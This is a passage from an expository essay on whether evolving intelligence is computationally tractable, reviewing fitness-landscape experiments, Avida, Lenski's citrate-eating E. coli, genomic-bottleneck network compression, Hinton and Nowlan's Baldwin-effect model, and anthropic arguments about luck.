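To measure a fitness landscape, biologists make every variant of a short stretch of DNA, let organisms carrying the variants compete, and count which ones become more common. The review by Srivastava and colleagues describes an early example from 2006, in which Weinreich and colleagues built all 32 combinations of five mutations in a gene that protects *E. coli* from an antibiotic. The five mutations can arise in 120 orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18. Selection could reach the best version of the gene, although epistasis blocked most of the orders.

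### A landscape of 262,144 variants

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured a much larger landscape in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the drug trimethoprim blocks. These letters specify three amino acids and have 4⁹, or 262,144, possible sequences. The researchers grew the edited bacteria with the drug in six parallel cultures, counted each variant before and after growth, and obtained fitness values for 99.7 per cent of the possible sequences.

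About 93 per cent of the variants don't make a working enzyme. The landscape has 514 local peaks, roughly as many as if fitness were assigned at random. Most of these peaks are less fit than the ordinary gene, and only 74 give high resistance. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations that started from random variants and took up one mutation at a time. Of these, 76.5 per cent reached a high-resistance peak, after an average of 5.6 mutations. Only 14 per cent would have done so if every peak were equally likely to attract a population. A more realistic simulation, which let variants compete within each population, gave 73.1 per cent.

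The high peaks attract so many populations because their basins are large. A peak's basin is the set of genotypes with at least one upward path to it. The median basin contains 28 genotypes for a low peak and 93,597 for a high one. All the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids in the middle position, and these two have nearly identical codons, so the peaks' basins overlap almost completely. The ecologist James O'Dwyer points out in Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) that nothing guaranteed the highest peaks would draw in most genotypes.

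The 76.5 per cent figure depends on which starting points are included. Papkou and colleagues analysed a connected network containing 52 per cent of the variants. They left out non-working variants whose neighbours don't work either. A population starting from one of these would be on a plateau. If no such population succeeded, the success rate over all variants would be about 40 per cent. But real bacteria wouldn't start from such variants, because they need the enzyme to grow.

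The choice of DNA positions may also have made the search look easier than it usually is. Papkou and colleagues picked these positions partly because resistance mutations often arise there. They argue that a less essential gene would tolerate more changes and might offer even more upward paths, but that positions which depend more strongly on one another could offer fewer.

Selection also had little advantage over blind search on a landscape this small. With 74 high peaks among 262,144 variants, blind search would find one in about 3,500 trials. Testing all 27 neighbours at each step takes about 150 trials over 5.6 steps. That is roughly a 20-fold reduction, whereas a genome with millions of useful bits would require an astronomically larger one.

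### Paths through many dimensions

A landscape can look more rugged than it is when only a few sites can vary, since a population stuck on a peak might escape by changing some other site. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) explored this in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, using computer models of RNA and protein folding in which every site could mutate.

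In these models, many sequences produce the same shape. There are about a billion RNA sequences 15 letters long, but they fold into only 431 shapes, with an average of about 800,000 sequences per shape. Single mutations link many of the sequences that share a shape into neutral networks, which a population can drift across without losing fitness. Different parts of a network border on different shapes, so drifting can bring a population within one mutation of a fitter shape.

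Greenbury and colleagues gave each shape a random fitness and made one shape the fittest. They then looked for a path from another shape to the fittest one along which fitness never fell.

| Model | Sequences per shape, on average | Chance that a path exists |
|---|---|---|
| RNA of 15 letters | 800,000 | 98% |
| Self-assembling tiles, up to three kinds | 100 million | 92% |
| Protein folded to fill a 5 × 5 square | 13,000 | 99.5% |
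| Protein folded to fill a 3 × 3 × 3 cube | 160 | 67% |
| Protein of 25 units, free to fold in any way on a flat grid | 8 | 1.3% |

The arrangement of the sequences matters as well as their number. When the researchers randomly swapped the shapes that sequences produced, the chance of a path fell from 97 to 38 per cent for 12-letter RNA and to zero for the cube. Allowing fewer sites to mutate also removed paths.

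A population may fail to find a path that exists. Greenbury and colleagues tested this with the shapes of natural RNA molecules 20 to 40 letters long. Nearly every search that finished found a path, although about half of the searches for 40-letter molecules ran out of computing time. In simulations of populations with many competing variants, the average chance of reaching the target by such a path was about 30 per cent for 20 letters and negligible for 40. When fitness instead rose with a shape's similarity to the target, every run that finished succeeded. Neutral networks removed the barriers, but the populations still needed fitness to rise towards the target.

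Redundancy reduces the number of trials a blind search needs. For RNA sequences of n letters, the number of shapes grows as about 1.76ⁿ, while the number of sequences grows as 4ⁿ. At 40 letters, finding a shape of average frequency takes about 2³³ trials, compared with 2⁸⁰ for a particular sequence. The number of trials still grows exponentially with length, but with a smaller base. Greenbury and colleagues warn that a molecule may also need particular letters to bind to something, which would shrink its neutral network.

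### What counts as navigable

Greenbury and colleagues call a landscape navigable if paths exist. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* defines navigability as the share of simulated populations that reach the highest peak within 1,000 mutational steps. A landscape can score well by one definition and badly by the other.

Srivastava and colleagues doubt that large basins explain why populations reach high peaks. A genotype belongs to a peak's basin if at least one upward path leads there, even if many others lead elsewhere. For long sequences built from four letters, with completely random fitness, an average peak's basin contains about 53 per cent of all genotypes. Higher peaks generally have larger basins, but Li and Zhang found in a 2025 analysis that this doesn't by itself make them easy to reach.

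The review therefore proposes a measure based on where populations end up, called navigational ruggedness:

*R* = 1 − Σ *P*(peak) × *f*(peak), summing over all peaks.

*P* is the probability that a population ends on a given peak, and *f* is that peak's fitness divided by the fitness of the highest one. If 80 per cent of populations reach the highest peak and the rest stop at a peak half as fit, *R* is 0.1. If only 20 per cent reach the highest peak, *R* is 0.4. *R* is closer to what we want to know about evolution, but calculating it requires running the search, so it can't predict the outcome on a landscape too large to simulate. Srivastava and colleagues demonstrated it on landscapes of 256 genotypes.

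Newer measurements broadly agree with those of Papkou and colleagues. The review reports that the landscape of TetR, a bacterial protein that regulates genes, is also rugged yet navigable. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, the peaks lie about as far apart as random genotypes, so many starting points may have a high peak nearby. But biologists have mapped few landscapes in this much detail, and Srivastava and colleagues say it isn't known whether such landscapes are common in nature.

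Real populations can also cross valleys. A harmful mutation may survive in a few individuals until one of their descendants acquires a second mutation that makes the pair beneficial. Sex speeds up the climb towards a nearby peak, but it can then trap the population there by breaking up the rare combinations of mutations that would lead off it. Animals reproduce sexually and have smaller populations than bacteria, so results from simulated bacteria may not apply to them.

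### Mutation favours simple forms

Mutation is also biased towards certain forms in systems other than RNA. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together. Sixteen tiles can form about 13 million shapes. Although the simulation made all the shapes equally fit, the 17 most symmetrical accounted for about 30 per cent of the outcomes, compared with the one in 770,000 expected if all shapes were equally likely. Natural protein complexes are similarly biased towards symmetry.

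The explanation comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A symmetrical shape needs few instructions because its parts repeat. This leaves more of the genome free to vary, so more genomes produce that shape. Johnston and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the probability *P* that a random genome produces a form of complexity *K*:

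*P* ≤ 2^(−*aK* − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given system. If *a* is 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the limit about a thousandfold. Simple forms can be rare too, but complex ones can't be common.

The same bias makes complex targets harder to find. Martin and colleagues studied biomorphs, branching figures that Dawkins grew on a computer from nine numerical genes. They examined all 46 million genotypes within a fixed range, which produce about 10 million figures. Some simple figures have around 100,000 genotypes each, but about 9 million figures have only two. In one simulation, a population could evolve into either of two figures fitter than its current one, and mutation produced the less fit one about 50 times as often. That figure usually took over before the other had appeared.

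Dawkins ran into this problem when he failed to record the genotype of an insect-shaped figure and took a long time to find it again. Martin and colleagues chose a similar beetle, which only four of the 46 million genotypes produce. The shortest route to it from a dot takes 13 mutations, with 18 possible mutations at each step. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations on biomorphs in which, on average, 68 per cent of populations stopped at a local peak and 32 per cent were still wandering after a million steps.

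Whether the bias helped brains evolve depends partly on whether a useful brain has a short description. Johnston and colleagues add that the bias may be weak for complex traits that many genes affect, which probably include brain size and intelligence.

### Programs that evolved to compare numbers

Researchers can use computer programs to test directly whether intermediate rewards matter. In Avida, programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that programs receive extra processor time for completing tasks, which lets them reproduce faster.

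In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started with a program of 50 instructions that could copy itself but not perform any logic functions. With 26 possible instructions at each position, there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ programs of that length. The most complex function, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler functions also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did.

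The populations without intermediate rewards failed even though they tested more programs, about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million for the populations with those rewards. The failed populations together ran about a billion trials, enough for a blind search to find a 30-bit target.

No particular simpler function was essential, and populations reached EQU by many routes. Some routes included mutations that were harmful when they arose but became useful in combination with later ones. These results weaken the idea that evolution needs one specific sequence of steps, each an improvement on the last.

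But the researchers chose the rewards, and logic functions readily build on one another. The experiment shows how much selection gains from useful intermediate stages, but not how often such stages occur in nature. Even with all the rewards, 27 of the 50 populations did not evolve EQU in the time available.

### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli* bacteria descended from the same ancestor. Their flasks contain a little glucose, which they eat, and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. According to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*, the laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them. In 2003, the researchers noticed that the bacteria in one flask had begun to eat citrate after more than 30,000 generations.

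The delay could have meant that the change required one extremely rare mutation, or that it depended on earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability significantly more often, so some preparatory mutation had probably arisen by generation 20,000. The new ability depended on the population's genetic background, but it didn't need a whole set of mutations to appear at once (The Panda's Thumb, *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli*, 2008).

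Only one population in 12 succeeded, which seems to support the lucky reading, but the conditions also mattered. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained dozens of citrate-eating strains, some within 100 generations. Part of the long wait was therefore due to weak selection for the first steps in the original flasks.

A step also requires less luck in a larger population. The replays from early samples tested about 1.7 × 10¹³ cells, a negligible share of the roughly 3 × 10³⁷ cells that have carried a new mutation in the history of life. A step too rare for one laboratory could be routine for the world's bacteria, but it might not be for apes, which are far less numerous, although each ape carries many more new mutations than a bacterium does.

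### Evolving artificial neural networks

The experiments closest to evolving a brain use artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In an evolution strategy, a program makes copies of a network with randomly altered parameters, scores each copy on a task, and shifts the original's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to adjust all the parameters of language models with billions of them. Researchers had long doubted that the method could work for large networks, because random changes to so many parameters seemed unlikely to help. The team needed only 30 altered copies of the model per round, whereas earlier work on networks with a few million parameters or fewer had often used 10,000 or more. On a puzzle about combining numbers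 to reach a target, their method outperformed standard reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

Only 30 copies were enough to find a useful direction, but the search started from models that had already learned language and arithmetic from human text. It had to improve abilities the models partly had. A search that started from random parameters would have had almost nothing to select, because a network with random parameters never solves the puzzle.

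Evolution strategies can also train a network from scratch if the task gives partial credit. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict text this way, using populations of hundreds of thousands. Each slightly better prediction raised the score, so the network could improve from the start. But people had written the text it learned from and designed its structure. Neither experiment required the search to find a learning system through survival alone.

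### From short sequences to brains

Nobody has measured a fitness landscape for brains, and measuring a complete one would be impossible. A complete map of just 30 DNA letters would require measuring about 10¹⁸ variants. The genes that build a brain are far longer, and their effects depend on development, experience and other animals.

Small landscapes can also miss obstacles that matter on large ones. Nine sites are too few to contain the exponentially long climbs that Kaznatcheev and others constructed. Papkou and colleagues could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5 per cent, but an advantage of 1 per cent is large in animal evolution. Small landscapes can also exaggerate obstacles, because they leave out mutations elsewhere in the genome that might offer a way around a valley. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

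The measurements undermine one argument for intractability, that a landscape with many poor peaks must trap most populations. They give less support to the claim that a smooth path led to human minds. In the RNA simulations and in Avida, success depended heavily on whether partial progress raised fitness. For brains, the best evidence of partial progress comes from living animals, whose nervous systems range from 302 neurons in a nematode to billions in an ape, with many sizes in between. A lineage could therefore have moved through many workable stages. But selection doesn't usually push lineages toward larger brains, since most animals still have very small ones.

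## How evolving a learner makes the search smaller

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calculates the gap. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome's 3 billion letters hold 6 billion bits, about 600,000 times fewer. Evolution therefore had to find a much shorter set of instructions for growing a brain that could then learn.

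Most of the genome probably isn't part of those instructions, since comparisons with other mammals suggest that selection preserves only a small share of it. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) put that share at 8.2 per cent. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes a newer comparison of 240 species that puts it at 11.6 per cent or more, which is at least 332 million letters. These estimates come to roughly 500 million and 660 million bits for the whole body.

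Small animals don't have this problem. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. Its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. Human wiring can't be that uniform. Even allowing only one bit per synapse, *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ between people.

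Zador calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck, and infers that in animals with larger brains, such as mammals, the genome must encode rules for wiring instead of a list of connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. He also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game, which fits in a sentence but takes an enormous amount of computation to follow. Theorem 5 of Rich and colleagues similarly concerns a mind that is easy to specify but may be hopelessly slow to run.

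Zador thinks evolution found specific innate abilities as well as a general ability to learn. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the burrows of their biological parents. He argues that if two species end up equally capable, the one that needs less learning will outcompete the other, because fewer of its young die before they become competent. Learning is an advantage when the surroundings change quickly or when it leads to better performance in the end. On this view there are two nested searches, an outer one by evolution and an inner one by each animal during its lifetime.

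### Compressing a network into a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how short a specification can be. They gave every neuron in a large artificial network a binary tag, loosely modelled on the marker molecules on real neurons. A much smaller network served as the genome. It took the tags of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair built the large network. They trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the trained connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

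| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Performance before any further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94%, against 98% for an ordinary trained network |
| The same | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76%, against 89% |
| The video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | Nearly as good as after training |
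| Making a simulated cheetah run | Not stated | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level |

Random guessing scores 10 per cent on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths in the digit network, its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, so the small network had stored something about the wiring itself.

These ratios are still far below what a human brain requires. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of the researchers, puts the brain's compression at 400,000-fold and says the technology can't match it yet. However, doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each tag, so the rules for a large network can be almost as short as those for a small one.

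The experiments show that short specifications of capable networks exist, but not that evolution could find them. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every parameter. They also copied what the large network had learned into the genome, although animals don't write what they learn into their genes.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to a network that grows by adding copies of a module. The network has to compute parity, which means determining whether the last *N* digits of a sequence contain an odd number of 1s. Training the connections between modules directly takes a number of parameters proportional to *N* × *M*², where *M* is the number of neurons in a module. If a small network generates those connections instead, the number of parameters hardly changes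 as *N* grows. Parity can't evolve in Valiant's model if only the finished function is useful. Here the network had to learn two digits before it moved on to three, and so on, which supplied useful intermediate stages. But they also relied on gradient descent, and they leave evolutionary search to future work.

Other researchers do evolve the generator. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) uses HyperNEAT, an established method of this kind, for networks whose neurons change as the animal develops.

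Blind search was enough in one case. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) grew networks from genomes of 54 numbers that control how simulated chemicals spread and how cells divide and connect. They drew 50,000 genomes at random and had each resulting network balance a pole on a moving cart. About 95 per cent did badly, but 769 balanced it almost perfectly. That is one genome in 65, a target of only six bits, even though 54 numbers take hundreds of bits to write down. Balancing a pole is a very easy task, so this result is weak evidence of how common good genomes are for harder ones.

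### How much the shorter specification saves

A specification's length is an upper limit on what a search has to find, since many specifications may work. Taken at face value, the lengths imply a vast saving, because the program in human DNA, which Baum estimates at 80 million bits, is about 46 million times shorter than Zador's full list of connections.

Evolving a learner doesn't make the search small enough for blind search, because all the cells that have ever lived could have covered only 133 bits, or about 10⁴⁰ trials. The smallest genome network for handwritten digits has 613 parameters. Even if each parameter had just two possible values, finding a single working combination would take about 10¹⁸⁴ trials.

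The saving could determine whether cumulative selection can complete the search. Selection can produce Baum's 80 million bits, but at one bit per generation, a list of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits would take at least 500,000 times as many generations as the human line has had since the first nervous systems.

That comparison assumes that selection always has a beneficial mutation to favor, but a short specification doesn't guarantee one. A mutation in a wiring rule changes many connections at once, so it might improve a whole region of the brain or wreck it.

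### Hinton and Nowlan's needle in a haystack

Learning can help evolution even when the fitness landscape has no gradient for selection to follow. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed this with a deliberately extreme model. An organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations (about a million) improves its fitness.

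Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three versions. Version 1 makes the connection, which is always the right choice, and version 0 leaves it out. The third version, written "?", leaves the decision to learning. During its life, the organism tries random settings for all its "?" connections and stops if it finds the good network. Its children inherit its genes but none of what it learned.

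Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, give the details. The population has 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 learning trials each. At the start, half of all genes are "?", and the rest are divided equally between 1 and 0. An organism that never finds the good network has a fitness of 1. One born with it has a fitness of 20. One that finds it on trial *g* has a fitness of

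1 + 19 × (1,000 − *g*)/1,000,

so success on trial 100 is worth 18.1 and success on trial 500 is worth 10.5.

A single 0 makes success impossible, and only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no 0s. Each of these has roughly a one in six chance of finding the right settings, so a success tends to occur within the first few generations, and that organism leaves many more offspring than the others. Organisms with fewer "?" genes learn faster and leave more offspring, so selection can now improve the population gradually. The 0s disappear well before generation 50. Many "?" genes remain, because an organism with only a few of them learns so quickly that being born with the answer brings little benefit.

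This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which the ability to learn something guides the evolution of genes for it.

### Who pays for the trials

Hinton and Nowlan point out that the search used far fewer organisms than the 2²⁰ possible combinations, since twenty generations contain only 20,000. But each organism is allowed up to 1,000 learning trials, for a total of up to 2 × 10⁷, about 19 times the number of combinations. Even a single generation allows about as many trials as there are combinations. Counted in trials, learning took no less work than blind search, but it shifted that work from producing organisms to neural operations.

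Evolving a learner can still take less computation overall. Hinton and Nowlan describe a learning trial as "almost as helpful" to the search as a new organism, while taking much less time and energy. Suppose the organisms were nematodes, each performing about 10¹⁰ neural operations in its life. Then 20,000 of them would perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, including all their learning, while a million would perform 10¹⁶.

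If learning is blind, however, it adds only 20 or 30 bits to what a species can find, because a lifetime limits the number of trials. A nematode making one trial per second for 12 days could make about a million, enough to find 20 bits. A person doing the same for 32 years could make about a billion, enough to find 30 bits. The 10³¹ worm-like animals since the first neurons could have found 103 bits without learning and about 123 with it, still far short of Baum's 80 million.

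The model also assumes that an organism can recognise the good network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that this ability has to come before the Baldwin effect. An animal can tell that it has caught its prey, but it is harder to see how an ape could tell that it had hit on a better way of thinking.

### Did the population need to learn?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They thought mating would break up the good combination even if it arose, so that fewer than one child would inherit it on average. Santos and colleagues show that this is wrong. A child takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other after it. If the first parent has the good combination and the second is random, the remaining genes are all correct with probability 1/2 when there is one of them, 1/4 when there are two,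 and so on. The average over the 19 possible points is about 1/19. An organism with a fitness of 20 therefore has about 20/19 children with the good combination, which is slightly more than one. In a large population the number is nearer two, because the organism can be either the first or the second parent.

They then ran the model without learning, with half of all genes correct at the start. In 14 of 100 runs, the whole population came to carry the good combination within 150 generations. With 100,000 organisms, this took only 28 generations on average, or 2.8 million genotypes, so this search also tested no fewer genotypes than trying every combination would. Santos and colleagues estimate that one extra organism is equivalent to about ten learning trials.

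Two of the same researchers, Fontanari and Santos (2017), later found a much larger benefit from learning in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*. They used Hinton and Nowlan's original mix of genes and ran each population until all its members were identical. The good combination took over completely in 16.7 per cent of runs with learning, compared with an estimated chance of about one in ten million without it.

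The two results differ because the papers treat the "?" genes differently when there is no learning. The earlier paper in effect divided them equally between right and wrong. The later one kept them but made them useless, so a random organism had one chance in 4²⁰, about a trillion, of being born with the answer. The earlier comparison seems fairer to evolution without learning, since a species that couldn't learn would gain nothing by leaving half its connections undecided. In that comparison, 1,000 non-learners succeed about as often as 1,000 learners.

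The remaining effect is real but limited. Learning helps a small population that already has many undecided genes, but Fontanari and Santos find that it lowers the odds of success when such genes are rare. Whether learning helps also depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which flexibility speeds up evolution towards a sharp peak but slows it towards a smoother, bell-shaped one. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that most simulations of the effect still use simple strings of bits. Santos and colleagues found no clear evidence of the effect in nature, but they say they haven't shown that it is unlikely to happen there.

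The most important limit for a hard search is that each organism needs more trials as the model gets bigger. About half the genes start as "?", so the number of trials needed grows as 2^(*L*/2), where *L* is the number of connections. With 30 connections and only 1,000 trials, even an arbitrarily large population takes more than 1,000 generations. With 100 connections, each organism would need about 10¹⁵ trials, which would take 36 million years at one per second. Fontanari and Santos find that the best number of trials grows a little more slowly, as about 2^(0.4*L*). If that held for 100 connections, the trials would still take 35,000 years in every lifetime.

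In another footnote, Hinton and Nowlan write that evolution's success is a good reason to think its landscape is well structured, but that the landscape might be less well structured without learning and other adaptive processes. Learning in brains may therefore provide some of the smoothness that lets selection build them.

### The work left to each lifetime

If evolution found only a learner, each individual must learn the rest, which raises the question of whether that learning is tractable. Settling even one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses within 32 years would require a rate of 100,000 bits per second. Trial and error can't reach that rate if each trial reveals only success or failure. Either most synapses don't need precise settings, or brains learn from a much richer source of information, such as the constant stream of sights and sounds.

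Hinton and Nowlan expected real learners to do better than theirs, because most tasks give some sign of progress that a learner can follow. A learner can also start with a bias towards the right answers. Zador notes that researchers trained one image-recognition system on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, for a year would get about three times that many answers.

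Evolution can supply such a bias. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting connections of networks that had to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. They trained every network briefly and selected the best performers, but the offspring inherited only the connections their parent had before training. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes through the data to learn the task, down from 1,597. Before training, it performed no better than its earliest ancestors, so evolution had made the task easier to learn without storing the answer. Shuvaev and colleagues found the opposite in their photograph task, where the compressed networks started out better but then learned no faster than others.

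Learning did not replace the outer search in either experiment. In the pole-balancing experiment, it helped little unless that search had already found wiring that came close to working. Medvid and colleagues used a simple learning rule that let the connections change with use, and they picked the best learning settings for each network separately. Networks that were already fairly good gained about 61 points out of 500 on average, while the weak ones gained about two.

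We have direct evidence that the inner search is computationally feasible for humans. A brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, and nearly every child learns to speak, recognise faces and plan ahead within a fraction of that time. This has happened billions of times, so neither luck nor an observation selection effect can explain it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues may be right that no method learns quickly from every possible distribution of behaviour, but children evidently either don't face the hard cases or are born with enough bias to avoid them.

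A child learns from people who already speak a language and who pass on counting, tools and ways of arguing that took thousands of generations to accumulate. The 10²⁴ operations therefore cover learning these things from others, but not the computation that went into inventing them. They also exclude the search for a genome that can build such a learner, and any exponential computation or extraordinary luck in the origin of the human brain would have to be in that search.

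## How much of the result could be luck

Bats navigate by sonar, which is fair evidence that sonar isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. If it were, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that the same reasoning fails for intelligence, because intelligent creatures always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved.

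Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, most planets with life produce human-level minds, and in Hard Intelligence, one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Any observers in either scenario would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. Evidence unaffected by this observation selection effect has to concern something that could have differed between civilisations, such as how late intelligence appeared or how often similar abilities evolved.

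### Luck measured in bits

An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵇ takes *b* bits of luck, so ten heads in a row take ten bits. Extra planets work like extra blind trials. If the observable universe has 10²² planets where intelligence could evolve, then a success that takes about 73 bits of luck should happen about once among them. Success on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 3,322 bits, far too many for 10²² planets to make it likely.

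Blind search could have found only a small part of the information in a genome. All the cells that have ever lived on Earth could have found about 133 bits this way, enough to specify 31 amino acids. The cells of 10²² such planets could have found about 206 bits, enough for 48. Even 3,322 bits would specify only 1,661 letters of DNA, the length of one or two bacterial genes. That is 0.004 per cent of the 80 million bits that Baum estimated for the program in human DNA. For luck to supply all 80 million, the number of planets would need about 24 million digits. So even under Hard Intelligence, selection produced nearly all of the program, and luck supplied only a few parts that selection couldn't reach.

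The universe may be infinite, however. If it is, and conditions vary enough from place to place, anything with a probability above zero happens somewhere. Our existence would then put no limit on how improbable our evolution was.

We are still unlikely to have evolved by a route that took more luck than necessary. Suppose minds like ours can evolve by a route that takes 50 bits of luck or one that takes 500. The 50-bit route would produce about 10¹³⁵ times as many civilisations, so we should expect to have come that way. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) argues similarly that if a much easier path to intelligence existed, we should expect to see it in our own history.

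### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows this, but nobody can see into the other rooms. A woman learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

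Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random member of her reference class, the observers she counts herself among. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent are if it landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Before she knows her room number, she should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that she is in one of the first ten rooms cancels this exactly, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

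Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should suspect tails. The analogy is imperfect because people who aren't called can notice that they weren't, unlike people who never exist.

The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Under SSA, with civilisations as the reference class, our existence is equally likely in both of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios and so favours neither. Other traits can still be informative. If echolocating animals exist on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with civilisations, finding them on Earth multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 100.

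Under SIA, someone who initially considered the scenarios equally likely should conclude that Non-hard Intelligence is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it produces that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that this could overwhelm almost any other evidence. Even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

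SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable. Our planet took 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation, and we see no aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would have that evidence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

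Many people find SIA hard to accept because it settles such questions almost without evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. A commenter on *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* blames careless use of infinity for this, not SIA. But large finite numbers cause a similar problem. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues imagine a theory on which every planet has a huge number of copies "on other planes", and note that a believer in SIA would struggle to reject it.

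SSA's answers depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If the woman's class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA leaves heads and tails equally likely. The choice could also make a large difference in the case of evolution. Suppose the class includes every animal that has experiences, and that animals are equally common in both scenarios. Under Hard Intelligence, almost no member of the class would belong to a civilisation, so finding oneself human would favour Non-hard Intelligence about as strongly as SIA does.

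Someone who accepts SIA needs little evidence from Earth's history to decide whether intelligence is hard to evolve. That evidence matters most to people who use SSA with civilisations as the reference class.

### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out a coincidence between how long intelligence took to evolve on Earth and how long the planet stays habitable. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion. The two times are similar even though biology determines the first and the physics of stars determines the second.

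If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late in their habitable period. Carter therefore thought that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, because it depends on one or more hard steps.

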